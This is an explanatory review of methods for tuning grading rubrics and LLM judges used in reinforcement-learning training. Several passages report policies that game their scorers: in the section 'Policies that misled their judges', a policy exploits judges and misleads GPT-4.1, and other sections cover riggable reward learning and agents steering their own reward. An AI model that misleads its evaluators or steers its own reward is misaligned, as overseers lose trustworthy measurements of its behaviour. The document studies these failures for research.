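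These instructions told a model how to answer questions, but a search over judge prompts would also keep whatever scores better. If every candidate needed a full training run, the search would probably compare only a few rubrics, which would keep κ small. But each candidate's score would then also include random variation from its training run.

Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but none beat taking the best one over a complete run. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection worked better. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points, which would take a few hundred questions.

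### A search that used its test set

The 500-step reward search by Ahmadi and colleagues ranked all 50 candidates on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, then put the ranked scores into the prompt for the next round of reward programs. This is *test-set leakage*, in which questions meant for the final check influence what the search produces. The leak was narrow because the prompt included names and overall scores but no test questions. The language model writing the rewards could pick up which kinds of reward did well on this test set without learning any answers.

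Ahmadi and colleagues retrained their best combination of rewards with two more random seeds. Accuracy was 66.0 percent in the original run and 65.2 and 62.7 percent in the new ones, and they report the mean of all three, 64.6 percent. The mean of the two new runs, 64.0 percent, is a better estimate of the accuracy of another run, because the combination was selected for its score in the original run. All three policies answered the same test questions, so retraining could correct for luck in the original run but not for the chance that those questions favored this combination. The published confidence interval for the original run, 63.5 to 68.6 percent, doesn't correct for the selection either, because it is calculated as if the researchers had picked the combination in advance.

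The leakage probably did little damage. At this accuracy, the standard error on 1,319 questions is 1.3 points. Even if all 50 candidates had been equally good, luck with the questions would have raised the best score by only about 3 points, and most candidates were far behind the leaders. The best combination beat the three fixed rewards alone by about 20 points, so leakage can't account for that gain.

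The order of the leading candidates is much less certain. The best combination's F1 was 0.6 points higher than the runner-up's, but its own three runs spanned 2.4 points. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore call that comparison exploratory. They could have avoided the leak by ranking candidates on some of the 7,473 training questions and saving the test set for the end.

### When another judge keeps score

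Larger tests reduce noise, but they don't correct a consistent mistake. Suppose a second judge supplies the outer score because the task has no answer key. A policy trained on reward A gives good answers 76 percent of the time, and one trained on reward B does so 72 percent of the time. But B's policy has picked up a habit that the second judge overrates, which raises its measured score to 78 percent. The search then picks B about 68 percent of the time with 200 test questions, and 99 percent of the time with 5,000.

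If the training judge overrates a habit, the inner loop makes that habit more common. If the second judge overrates it too, the outer loop can keep the instructions that produced it. Two judges protect against this only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Judges share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula converts n equally correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

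n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.21, or about 5. The most accurate judges had even more strongly correlated errors, including judges from different companies.

Judges can make the same errors even when they use a rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with specialized decision models that apply rubrics, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way this happens, in which a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Judges in that study overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same family. *Great Models Think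 Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. If this holds during tuning, a search scored by a judge could favour rewards that make the policy more like that judge. None of these studies tested this, because they scored existing models and answers.

### How a proxy and the true score part

Researchers had measured the effect of optimizing against an imperfect scorer before rubric training became common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences between pairs of answers, then trained policies on the proxies. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while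 the proxy's score continued to rise. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold reward well:

gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. α sets how fast the policy improves, and β sets how much the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Under this formula, the improvement falls to zero when d is e (about 2.7) times its value at the gold reward's peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could train on them for longer before the gold reward fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves the term *over-optimization* for the falling part of the curve, where raising the proxy's score lowers the true reward.

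Random noise usually can't cause that fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises the gold reward on average, though by less than the proxy score rises, as in the example with eight policies. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn to score longer answers higher, which could be right for every answer in its training data but wrong for the much longer ones the policy later writes.

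An outer score from a judge is also a proxy. Choosing among a few dozen candidates optimizes that score much less than thousands of policy updates optimize the training reward. But those updates can lead the model to behavior that the judge wrongly scores highly, and a single comparison is then enough for the outer loop to select the reward that produced it.

### Policies that misled their judges

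The closest test of judges in this role is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge. They had it grade about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, then used the grades to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored directly. The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on the small judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. Finally, gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

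The table compares four of the small judges. Agreement with the gold-standard judge is scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

| Training judge | Agreement on a fixed set of answers | Policies' scores from the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, scores directly | 87.8 | Over-optimized |
| Same, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Over-optimized |
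| 8 billion, reasons first, trained only on the grades | 86.0 | Over-optimized |
| 8 billion, reasons first, also trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising, to a high level |

Most policies trained with judges that scored directly eventually got a 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Rubrics made the judge agree more closely with the gold standard. They helped especially before the judge had extra training, when they raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. But policies trained with rubrics still learned to exploit the judge. The rubrics stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't show what revising them would have done.

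Reading the answers shows that results like the one in the last row are not the success they appear to be. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from a policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter version of this judge and found that it earned its high scores by misleading the gold-standard judge instead of answering well. Changing the gold-standard judge's prompt to counter the behaviour didn't stop it. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which judges a popular public benchmark by comparing answers in pairs. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy, which has 8 billion parameters, to the benchmark's standard opponent about 90 percent of the time. This put the policy above several much stronger models. The other two policies did not do as well on that benchmark.

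This study did not run an outer loop. But an outer loop that tuned the training judge by gpt-oss-120b's scores would have picked a judge of this kind, and checking the inspected policy with GPT-4.1 would have supported the choice.

The judges that reasoned first may have produced this result because they learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning. They could have picked up its blind spots along with its standards, so a policy that learned to mislead one of them would also mislead the gold-standard judge. In one comparison that fits this explanation, two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with the gold standard almost equally often, at 85.9 and 85.1. But only policies trained with the first, which had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning, later scored highly with that judge. The experiments don't establish that shared blind spots were the cause.

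In 2022, Gao and colleagues assumed that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and they warned that their curves might stop holding once models could. A judge's score can still serve as an outer score for routine comparisons, but someone has to read a sample of the winning policy's answers. Tasks with answer keys also help, as in DERL.

### A learner that can choose its reward

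So far the outer score has been a fixed measurement, whether accurate or not. But when a system learns what to reward while the policy trains, the policy's behaviour can affect what the system learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this for an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximize it. The paper defines a *learning process* as a rule that uses everything the agent has done and seen to assign a probability to each possible reward function.

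They use the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as settling the matter. Being a banker pays 10 under the banker's reward, and being a doctor pays 1 under the doctor's. The same learning process can have quite different properties, depending on what the parents would say:

- **Riggable:** the mother would say banker and the father doctor. The child can choose the reward by choosing whom to ask. In general, a process is riggable if the agent's behaviour changes the reward function it should expect to end up with.
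- **Unriggable but influenceable:** each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whoever the child asks, so the child can't improve the odds. But if the parents happen to disagree, the result still depends on the choice of parent.
- **Uninfluenceable:** the parents always agree. Asking only reveals a fact that was already settled.

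Rigging can make an agent do things that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whatever the child becomes. Asking her wastes a point under both possible reward functions. But a child who knows what each parent will say still asks the mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid, where an agent that asked neither parent gave equal weight to the doctor's and the banker's rewards. When both parents would have said doctor, the agent learned to ask neither and went straight for the banker's money. It expected a reward of 4.9 but earned −0.1 under the doctor's reward, which was the correct one.

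The proposed remedy is to set the reward to what the process would have learned if the agent had followed a fixed default behaviour, such as always asking the mother. The agent can still ask the father, but doing so no longer changes the goal.

Many rubric-tuning systems are riggable by this definition, if we treat the final rubric as the learned reward. In MetaRubric, for example, a policy with different errors would end up with a different rubric, although Fan and Yoon's check on rewordings limits the difference. *RubricArmor* points out that rubrics updated during training adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced, so which loopholes the system can close depends on what the policy happens to write.

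We shouldn't conclude that these policies try to steer their rubrics. The child in the example knows how the learning process works and plans around it, whereas GRPO scores each answer under the current rubric and gives the policy no credit for that answer's effect on later rubrics. For example, a policy could keep an easy criterion in *RARE*'s rubric by making one script in eight fail it, but GRPO would give that script a lower advantage and make such failures rarer.

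### An outer loop that rewards looking ahead

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when that sort of short-sightedness fails. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learner's data that its own behaviour causes. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by driving away the readers who are hard to predict, rather than by understanding its readers better. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *hidden* if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would.

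One of their tests is a repeated game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained each agent to maximize only the current round's score, so it should learn to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

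They then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes their learning rates. Larger populations often learned to cooperate. The reward was the same, and each agent's own training still ignored the future. But agents that happened to cooperate did better over time, so the outer loop copied them.

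A simulated news service gave a similar result. Readers became more interested in the topics they saw and used the service less if the top article didn't suit them. With the outer loop, recommenders reached high accuracy sooner, but the readership and its interests also changed faster. At the same accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop caused larger changes than those without it when accuracy was above about 60 percent, and smaller changes when it was below.

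Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that a learner seldom benefits from changes it caused itself. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in one setting with ten agents and selection after every step. Context swapping didn't work well in the news simulation.

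### What rubric tuning has in common with these cases

An outer loop could favour a policy that steers its own rubric only if several conditions hold at the same time. The table compares the systems described so far against these conditions.

| Condition | In rubric-tuning systems |
|---|---|
| The policy's answers affect later rubrics | Holds in MetaRubric, MPO, RARE, RACE and EvoRubrics, among others |
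| Some of those rubrics would be easier to score well on | Very likely, since policies meet some criteria far more often than others |
| Something rewards the policy for its effect on later rubrics | Not ordinary GRPO, which uses only the current scores |
| An outer loop copies policies that scored well | Not usual, since most outer loops change only the rubric or the model that writes it |
| The score used for copying depends on the changing rubric | Possible if developers pick checkpoints or runs by training reward |
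| A policy learns to steer its rubric | No study described here has shown this |

DERL-full comes closest to the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments because it starts each round of training from the previous round's best policy, and so selects the policy's parameters as well as the reward formula. But its outer score comes from a fixed set of validation tasks with checked results, and a policy can't make those tasks easier. The systems in which the policy affects the rubric mostly train one policy at a time, so there are no other policies to copy.

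A developer could create these conditions with a fairly ordinary change. Suppose they train twenty policies, update each one's rubric based on its answers, and regularly copy the policies with the highest current rewards. A policy whose mistakes happened to lead to lenient criteria would score higher and be copied more often, even though no policy had planned it. Scoring all twenty on one fixed rubric before copying would remove the direct benefit of lenient criteria, although a policy could still exploit errors in the fixed rubric.

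Choosing which version of a rubric to trust is harder when the revisions might be improvements. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines a similar problem for AI systems that can change what people want. It compares eight definitions of acting in a person's interest, some of which give more weight to earlier preferences and others to later ones. Each definition is either too cautious to be practical or can permit undesirable influence. Rubrics are easier in one respect, because developers can keep the old version for comparison.

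## Tying the tuned rubric to a fixed reference

An *anchor* is a fixed reference that the tuning can't change, such as an old version of the rubric, human labels, expert writing or deliberately bad answers. Meta Policy Optimization had no anchor, and its essay rubric drifted until discourse, its original focus, earned only a fifth of the points. The systems below all tune a rubric by its agreement with an anchor, sometimes combined with signs of what the policy still gets wrong. None of them chooses a rubric by training a policy under each candidate.

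### A rising reward and a falling rubric score

Fan and Yoon motivate MetaRubric with a failure in ordinary training. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-5.4-mini. A panel of three stronger models then graded the policy's answers to test questions, counting a criterion as met only if all three judged it met. In both runs, the reward rose while the panel's scores fell. Part of the fall could come from growing disagreement within the panel, since a criterion earns no credit if even one model marks it unmet.

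In the deletion test, judges often kept giving credit for content that had been removed, which suggests a cause. Fan and Yoon ran the test on 1,000 answers and added a control that removed generic statements but left the required content in place. The table shows how often the judge still gave the credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
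| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A perfect judge would score near 0 percent in the first column and near 100 percent in the second. GPT-4o-mini withdrew credit only 11 percentage points more often when required content was removed than when filler was.

MetaRubric therefore has the judge give each criterion three scores between 0 and 1. *Satisfaction* measures whether the answer meets the requirement, *coverage* whether it contains the required information or action, and *support* whether the evidence backs it up. The criterion earns only the lowest of the three:

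credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

An answer that states the wrong sample size for a study covers the topic but doesn't satisfy the criterion. An answer that never mentions a sample size should get zero for coverage, and therefore zero credit, because credit is the minimum of the three scores. But the same judge gives all three, so taking the minimum helps only if the judge detects missing content more reliably when the prompt tells it to look for it. Fan and Yoon ran the deletion test with the ordinary judging prompt, not with this one.

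Two other parts of the system depend less on the judge. Each training question has a twin in which one relevant fact differs, such as the patient's age, so a generic answer that ignores that fact should do badly on at least one of the two. A small reader model also takes a multiple-choice test on the relevant facts, using only the policy's answer, and the test questions stay fixed throughout training.

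### Moving weight toward what the policy fails

Most criteria apply to a single question, which gives too little data to adjust them one by one. MetaRubric pools them by importance and by how they change between a question and its twin. The starting weights are 4 for nice-to-have criteria, 5 for should-have, 6 for must-have and 8 for things an answer must avoid. At the end of each stage, a separate grading pass measures how often the policy fails each group. The group's new weight is

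weight = starting weight × e^τ

where τ starts at zero and changes by 0.1 × (the group's failure rate − the average failure rate). Suppose the policy fails a group of must-have criteria 70 percent of the time and the average is 40 percent. Then τ rises by 0.03, and the weight goes from 6 to 6.18. After about six such stages it reaches its limit, which is 20 percent above the start.

That limit comes from the smallest gap between adjacent levels, the step from 5 to 6. The system also keeps the levels in order, because otherwise a nice-to-have criterion could rise to 4.8 while a should-have criterion fell to 4.2. It enforces this order separately for each way a criterion can change between twins, so the order could still reverse between criteria that change in different ways.

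MetaRubric's reweighting favors hard requirements, whereas EvoLM's temporal contrast rewards criteria that the policy has recently learned to meet. MetaRubric's rule therefore eases the worry that tuning will pull a rubric toward whatever is easy, but a high failure rate doesn't show that a requirement is worth learning. A badly written criterion that good answers rightly fail would also gain weight. And because GRPO gets no training signal from tied answers, the extra weight can only help with requirements that the policy sometimes meets.

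### Who checks the new wording

A language model rewords a criterion after reading the original rubric, the current rubric and an answer from the policy. The new wording must raise the judge's agreement with the reference panel on held-out answers by more than two percentage points, and it must pass the separate review of its meaning. The panel bases its verdicts on the original criteria and never sees the proposed wording.

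In the published HealthBench settings, however, GPT-5.4-mini is the training judge, the author of the revisions, the reviewer and the reference panel, in separate calls. The reference is therefore fixed but not independent of the judge it is supposed to correct. GPT-5.4-mini still gave credit in 70 percent of cases after the required content was gone. If it makes the same mistake when serving as the reference panel, a sharper wording that correctly withholds the credit would lower agreement, and the system would reject that wording.

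The agreement test is also a small one, with 20 held-out cases. If each case supplies one verdict, a single extra agreement raises the rate by five points and clears the threshold. Suppose a pointless rewording changes the verdict in 10 percent of cases, equally often in each direction. It would still pass about 35 percent of the time. The review of its meaning should stop most of the harmful ones, but passing the agreement test is only weak evidence that a wording is better. (The same settings allow one proposed revision per stage, which is hard to square with the 4,727 HealthBench criteria that changed, unless the limit applies to each question separately.)

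### What adaptation added

Fan and Yoon compared MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and three variants (DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO) that change how the policy learns from rewards. PubMedQA has an answer key, while GPT-5.5 graded the answers on HealthBench-Hard.

| Policy and test | Before training | GRPO | Best variant of GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
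| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b, HealthBench-Hard | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

MetaRubric's large gains over ordinary GRPO mostly disappear when it is compared with the best GRPO variant. On PubMedQA's 500 test questions, it leads the best variant by between one and nine questions. The variants could in principle be combined with an adaptive rubric, but the table gives little reason to think that tuning the rubric helps more than using a better training algorithm.

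The ablations are stronger evidence for adaptation. When Fan and Yoon froze both the wording and the weights, the 4-billion-parameter policy lost 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard. It scored about 9.9, slightly below ordinary GRPO, even though its training still included the three-part scoring, the twin questions and the multiple-choice reward. When they removed the evidence checks instead, the policy lost 1.2 points. Each figure comes from a single training run.

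In a further experiment, Fan and Yoon trained a new policy from the start on the finished rubric, which they kept fixed. The policy scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model and below ordinary GRPO with the original criteria. They conclude that the sequence of rubrics matters, because requirements that help late in training may work badly early on. This fits the earlier evidence that the best judge depends on the policy. Whether the final rubric is a good measure of answers remains unknown, since a rubric can work badly for training and still rank answers well.

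### Repairing a rubric against a useless answer

MetaRubric starts from physicians' criteria on HealthBench. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, have no such criteria, because their system writes its own medical questions and rubrics from reference texts. Its anchor is a minimal demand, that a rubric should score an honest answer well above a deliberately useless one. Before the policy trains on a question, the system runs this test:

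1. A frozen model reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to meet as many criteria as possible while being of no use.
2. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
3. The judge scores both. If the honest answer leads by at least 0.20, the question is ready for training.
4. Otherwise, the model proposes new criteria. The system keeps a reward only if the honest answer meets it and the useless one doesn't, and keeps a penalty only in the reverse case.
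5. A new useless answer tests the revised rubric. The system adopts the revision if the useless answer does better against the honest one by less than before.

The question enters training after at most two repairs, even if the useless answer still wins. Another language model reads the exploits and the training results, then rewrites the instructions for writing future questions and rubrics.

Nearly 99 percent of the first drafts failed the test, which is strict because it requires a lead of 0.20. The adopted repairs cut the useless answer's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01, and the honest answer moved ahead on about a third of those questions. But after the first repair made during training, the adversary still found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

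In the main result, a 9-billion-parameter policy gains 10.9 points on HealthBench Professional. About a quarter of that gain comes from the adversary.

| System | Score | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written questions and rubrics, fixed instructions | 0.424 | – |
| Instructions evolve during training, no adversary | 0.506 | 8.2 points |
| Adversary and repairs added | 0.533 | 2.7 points |

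The total gain also varied widely by type of task. Writing tasks improved by 39.1 points, while consultation and research tasks improved by 0.5 points each. Dai and colleagues suggest that rubrics for documents such as referral letters tend to reward the expected form, and that the repairs replace criteria about form with criteria about content.

They also collected 12,147 cases from training in which the answer that scored highest under the rubric lost a comparison made without the rubric. GPT-5.5 sorted the cases into categories. In a third of them, the answer the rubric scored highest contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalized. Ambiguous wording accounted for 29 percent. In 14 percent, the rubric's answer key was wrong, was out of date, or allowed only one of several acceptable answers. Missing rewards for useful content accounted for 1 percent or less.

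Yet about four-fifths of the criteria that the repairs added rewarded content, probably because a deliberately useless answer is mostly empty, so a criterion that requires something specific separates it from an honest one. A trained policy more often writes a full answer that contains an error, so the test probably protects better against empty answers than against confident errors.

It also relies too much on the honest answer, which comes from a language model and can be mistaken. If the honest answer recommends the wrong dose and the useless answer mentions no dose, a criterion rewarding the wrong dose would pass the filter in step 4. A faulty answer key can go undetected for the same reason.

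### Putting one criterion at a time on trial

*Rubrics on Trial* also generates its own pairs of answers, but it uses them to decide whether a single criterion deserves a place. For a proposed criterion, it makes two pairs:

- It writes an answer that meets the whole rubric, including the new criterion, then edits the answer as little as possible so that it fails that criterion.
- It writes the best answer it can that fails the new criterion, then edits that answer to meet it.

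A language model compares the answers in each pair. The criterion stays only if the version that meets it wins both times.

The second pair is meant to catch needless requirements. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two reasoning steps. Deleting the steps from a two-step answer leaves "29" with no justification, so the criterion looks useful in the first comparison. But an answer that rules out 21 and 27 in one step, as multiples of 3, is already good, and splitting that step in two doesn't improve it. The second comparison is therefore a tie, and the system drops the criterion.

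*Rubrics on Trial* presents this as a substitute for training a policy on every candidate rubric, and it proves when the substitute would be exact. Suppose training always produced the policy that fully satisfies rubric r while changing as little as possible from the initial policy π. That policy would be

πᵣ(y) = π(y | y satisfies r)

It would produce the initial policy's answers with those that fail the rubric removed. Comparing the answers that satisfy each rubric would then rank the rubrics exactly as full training would.

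Real training rarely works that well. A policy may never learn to meet the hardest criteria, and it learns what the judge credits, which isn't always what the rubric requires. This test doesn't account for learnability, because it estimates how good the answers would be if training succeeded. A reward for spread measures only whether the policy has something to learn from, so a criterion could pass either test and fail the other.

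Comparing answers catches bad criteria. When the researchers inserted a plausible but harmful criterion into HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the better rubric 40 percent of the time when it saw only the rubric texts and 91 percent of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each rubric. Across nine sets of labelled pairs, the judge averaged 79.2 percent accuracy with the finished rubrics and 71.1 percent with rubrics written in one attempt. When the search compared rubric texts instead of answers, average accuracy was 74.3 percent.

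The tuned rubrics also did better in the later policy training, though by smaller margins. Across three policies, scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, were 1.5 to 4.5 points higher than with rubrics written in one attempt and 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than with the strongest competing method. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers during training and GPT-4.1 graded the results, so the two may share some errors. The paper acknowledges that the comparator can misjudge answers it can't verify, such as complex code, and there are no human labels to correct it.

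### Learning from preference labels

Labels that exist before the search begins give a firmer anchor. Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tune the prompt p of a judge that grades images. Their objective is

choose p to maximize the average of P(the judge gives the human label | image, p)

A language model reads up to ten of the judge's errors at a time and rewrites the judge's prompt, repeating this for up to five rounds. With Qwen2.5-VL as the judge, the F1 score for identifying unsafe images rose from 0.65 to 0.80. On a harder task, rating AI-generated images on a seven-point scale, it rose only from 0.09 to 0.17. Better instructions can't give the judge an ability it lacks. Pan and colleagues didn't train a policy with the tuned judge, so their evidence covers only the judge's accuracy.

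*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, which trains the rubric writer and the judge together. The writer sees only the question. The judge then compares two answers under the rubric, and both models get a point if the judge picks the answer the dataset labels as better. The judge gets an additional reward for working through every criterion in the required format.

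This reward depends only on which answer wins, so unlike EvoLM's margin reward, it can't favour a rubric that ranks fewer pairs correctly.

The rubric writer and the judge take turns training. If the judge picks the right answer with probability p under a given rubric, its reward has variance p(1 − p). While the writer trains, the reward also varies because different rubrics give different values of p. Xu and colleagues therefore train the judge first, on stored rubrics, so that the writer later learns from a steadier signal. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy across the test sets from 74.8 to 72.4 percent. Rubric-RM, an earlier system that learned by imitation alone, scored 70.1 percent.

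The improvement carried over to the trained policies, but it was again smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers that the judge had ranked. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, the policy averaged 80.4 percent with Rubric-ARM and 79.5 with Rubric-RM. On two benchmarks of general helpfulness, it averaged 51.7 with Rubric-ARM and 48.6 with Rubric-RM. In separate GRPO runs, policies trained with Rubric-ARM also did better than those trained with RM-R1, a judge that generates reasoning before its verdict.

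When the judge is also being trained, rewarding agreement with labels doesn't ensure that the rubric keeps its meaning. The judge could learn which answers people prefer and rely less and less on the criteria, and its accuracy would still rise. To test whether the rubric matters, a developer could give the judge a rubric written for a different question and measure how far accuracy falls. The labels can also contain errors. Rubric-ARM's initial training draws on collections such as UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI feedback, and rewarding a rubric writer for matching labels also rewards it for reproducing their biases.

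### Expert writing as the standard

Good human writing is already plentiful and can serve as an anchor without new labels. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) remove one section from a published paper and have a model write a replacement of similar length. They then tune the prompt that tells another model how to write rubrics. The outer score is the gap between the average rubric scores of the experts' original sections and the model's replacements.

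When GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote sections and judged each other's work with ordinary model-written rubrics, the model's version beat the expert's every time. A small search for a better rubric, using 13 papers, raised the expert's margin over the model on the validation papers from −4.2 to +2.76. Most of the change came from lower scores for the model's sections, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' scores rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

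The first rubrics listed claims and results from across the paper, so they favoured sections that restated everything. The tuned ones rewarded including only what belongs in the section. The experts' lead over GPT-5.6 was larger for better papers, which is some evidence that the tuned rubrics measure quality and not merely human authorship. The lead was 1.39 points for papers that the researchers had classed as high quality, 0.95 for medium and 0.37 for low.

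This reward is discriminative, and its assumption about which answer is better is sounder than EvoLM's, because an expert's published section is more likely to be the better answer than the policy's latest output. The reward also adapts to the policy. Li and colleagues tuned a set of rubrics against the current model, trained the model on them, and then tuned a new set against the trained model. The table gives scores on each set, scaled so that the experts' writing gets 10.

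| Policy (Qwen3.5-27B) | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first rubrics | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After one round, the policy outscored the experts on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score fell by a third on the second set. Some of that drop is by design, because the second set came from a search for faults in that policy. The third column is the fairest test because no policy trained on those rubrics. It shows no gain after one round and a gain of 1.2 points after two.

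In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained policy's sections to the untrained policy's by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. These are small samples, but the margins are wide. Because the other policy had no such training, the comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from tuning the rubrics.

Even good rubrics need a capable judge. The weakest of the four judges that applied the tuned rubrics ranked a model's stories and encyclopedia articles above the human originals. Training on Wikipedia sections raised the policy's score from 2.7 to 4.0, and Li and colleagues attribute the small size of this gain partly to the training judge.

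The rubrics also failed to detect changes in style that a simple program can count. Sentences averaged 17 words in the human stories, 13 in the untrained policy's stories, and 27 after training. When Li and colleagues added a reward for resembling the human text in such measurable ways, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. Using the anchor also means assuming that the expert's version is always better, which will produce more false labels as models improve.

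### One labelled set for every version

All these anchors can contain errors, and a developer who tunes a system toward an anchor can't find them by measuring how well the system matches it. A more useful check relies on labels that aren't used for tuning. The developer collects a set of answer pairs, has people label which answer is better, and runs every version of the rubric on that set with the same judge.

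*Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization* (Zhen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a precedent for tuning a judge's prompt against human labels, though it trained no policy. The method starts without labels and has people grade only a few examples. It favors examples whose scores change when the judge runs again or the input is reworded, and it draws them from different kinds of content. The human grades then guide revisions of the prompt. The researchers measure the result on a separate, randomly chosen test set, because examples chosen for being difficult don't show how the judge does on ordinary ones, and a prompt's results on the examples used to tune it overstate how good it is.

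For a rubric that changes during training, the reference set should include answers from the initial policy, from later in training and from other models. The later answers don't exist at the start, so the developer has to add them in batches and score every version of the rubric, including the original, on each new batch. A few answers with required content deleted would also show whether the judge still gives credit for the missing content.

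The results should be reported alongside the policy's performance on held-out tasks. The table gives an invented example in which a separate policy was trained with each version of the rubric.

| Rubric | Judge accuracy, early answers | Judge accuracy, late answers | Policy's accuracy on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 61% | 52% |
| Revision A | 75% | 72% | 58% |
| Revision B | 66% | 57% | 58% |
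| Revision C | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Under the original rubric, the judge has become unreliable on the answers the policy now writes. Revision A corrects this and trains a better policy. Revision B trains an equally good policy but ranks answers less accurately than the original did, so its scores shouldn't be used as evidence of quality. Revision C ranks answers most accurately but trains a policy no better than the original's. Both measurements are needed, because the last column alone doesn't distinguish A from B, and choosing by judge accuracy alone would mean training with C.

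The last column takes a lot of compute because it needs a training run for every version of the rubric. The other columns need only judge calls. With 400 pairs and ten criteria checked one at a time, each version takes 8,000 calls, about as many as checking eight answers to each of 100 training questions.

A set of 400 pairs can detect moderate changes in accuracy. At 75 percent accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 points, but the difference between two versions scored on the same pairs can be measured more precisely because it depends only on the verdicts that change. For example, if a revision corrects 26 verdicts and makes 14 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.6. Ties need to be counted separately, because a rubric that scores two answers equally has a different fault from one that scores the worse answer higher.

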